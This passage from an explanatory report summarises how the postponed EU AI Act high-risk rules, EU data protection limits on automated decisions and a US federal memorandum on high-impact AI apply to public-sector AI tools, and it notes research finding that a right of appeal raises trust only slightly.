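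An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). An agent that only orders wound dressings would probably not count as high-risk, although its mistakes could harm patients.

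EU data protection law already applies, and the Dutch regulator used it to fine the finance minister. The law restricts decisions made solely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision when a lender relies on it heavily. An agency therefore can't be sure that having an official approve every score will avoid the restriction.

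An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office required US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and give those affected a way to appeal. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. A tool that only proposes contracts to cancel might not qualify, even if patients depend on those contracts.

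None of these laws generally requires an institution to run a randomised trial or show that its system improves the outcome it was bought to improve. A right of appeal may also do little to gain the trust of the people affected. *Automatically disadvantaged?*, a Max Planck Society summary of research on benefit recipients' views of AI in welfare decisions, reports that a hypothetical right to appeal raised their trust only slightly.
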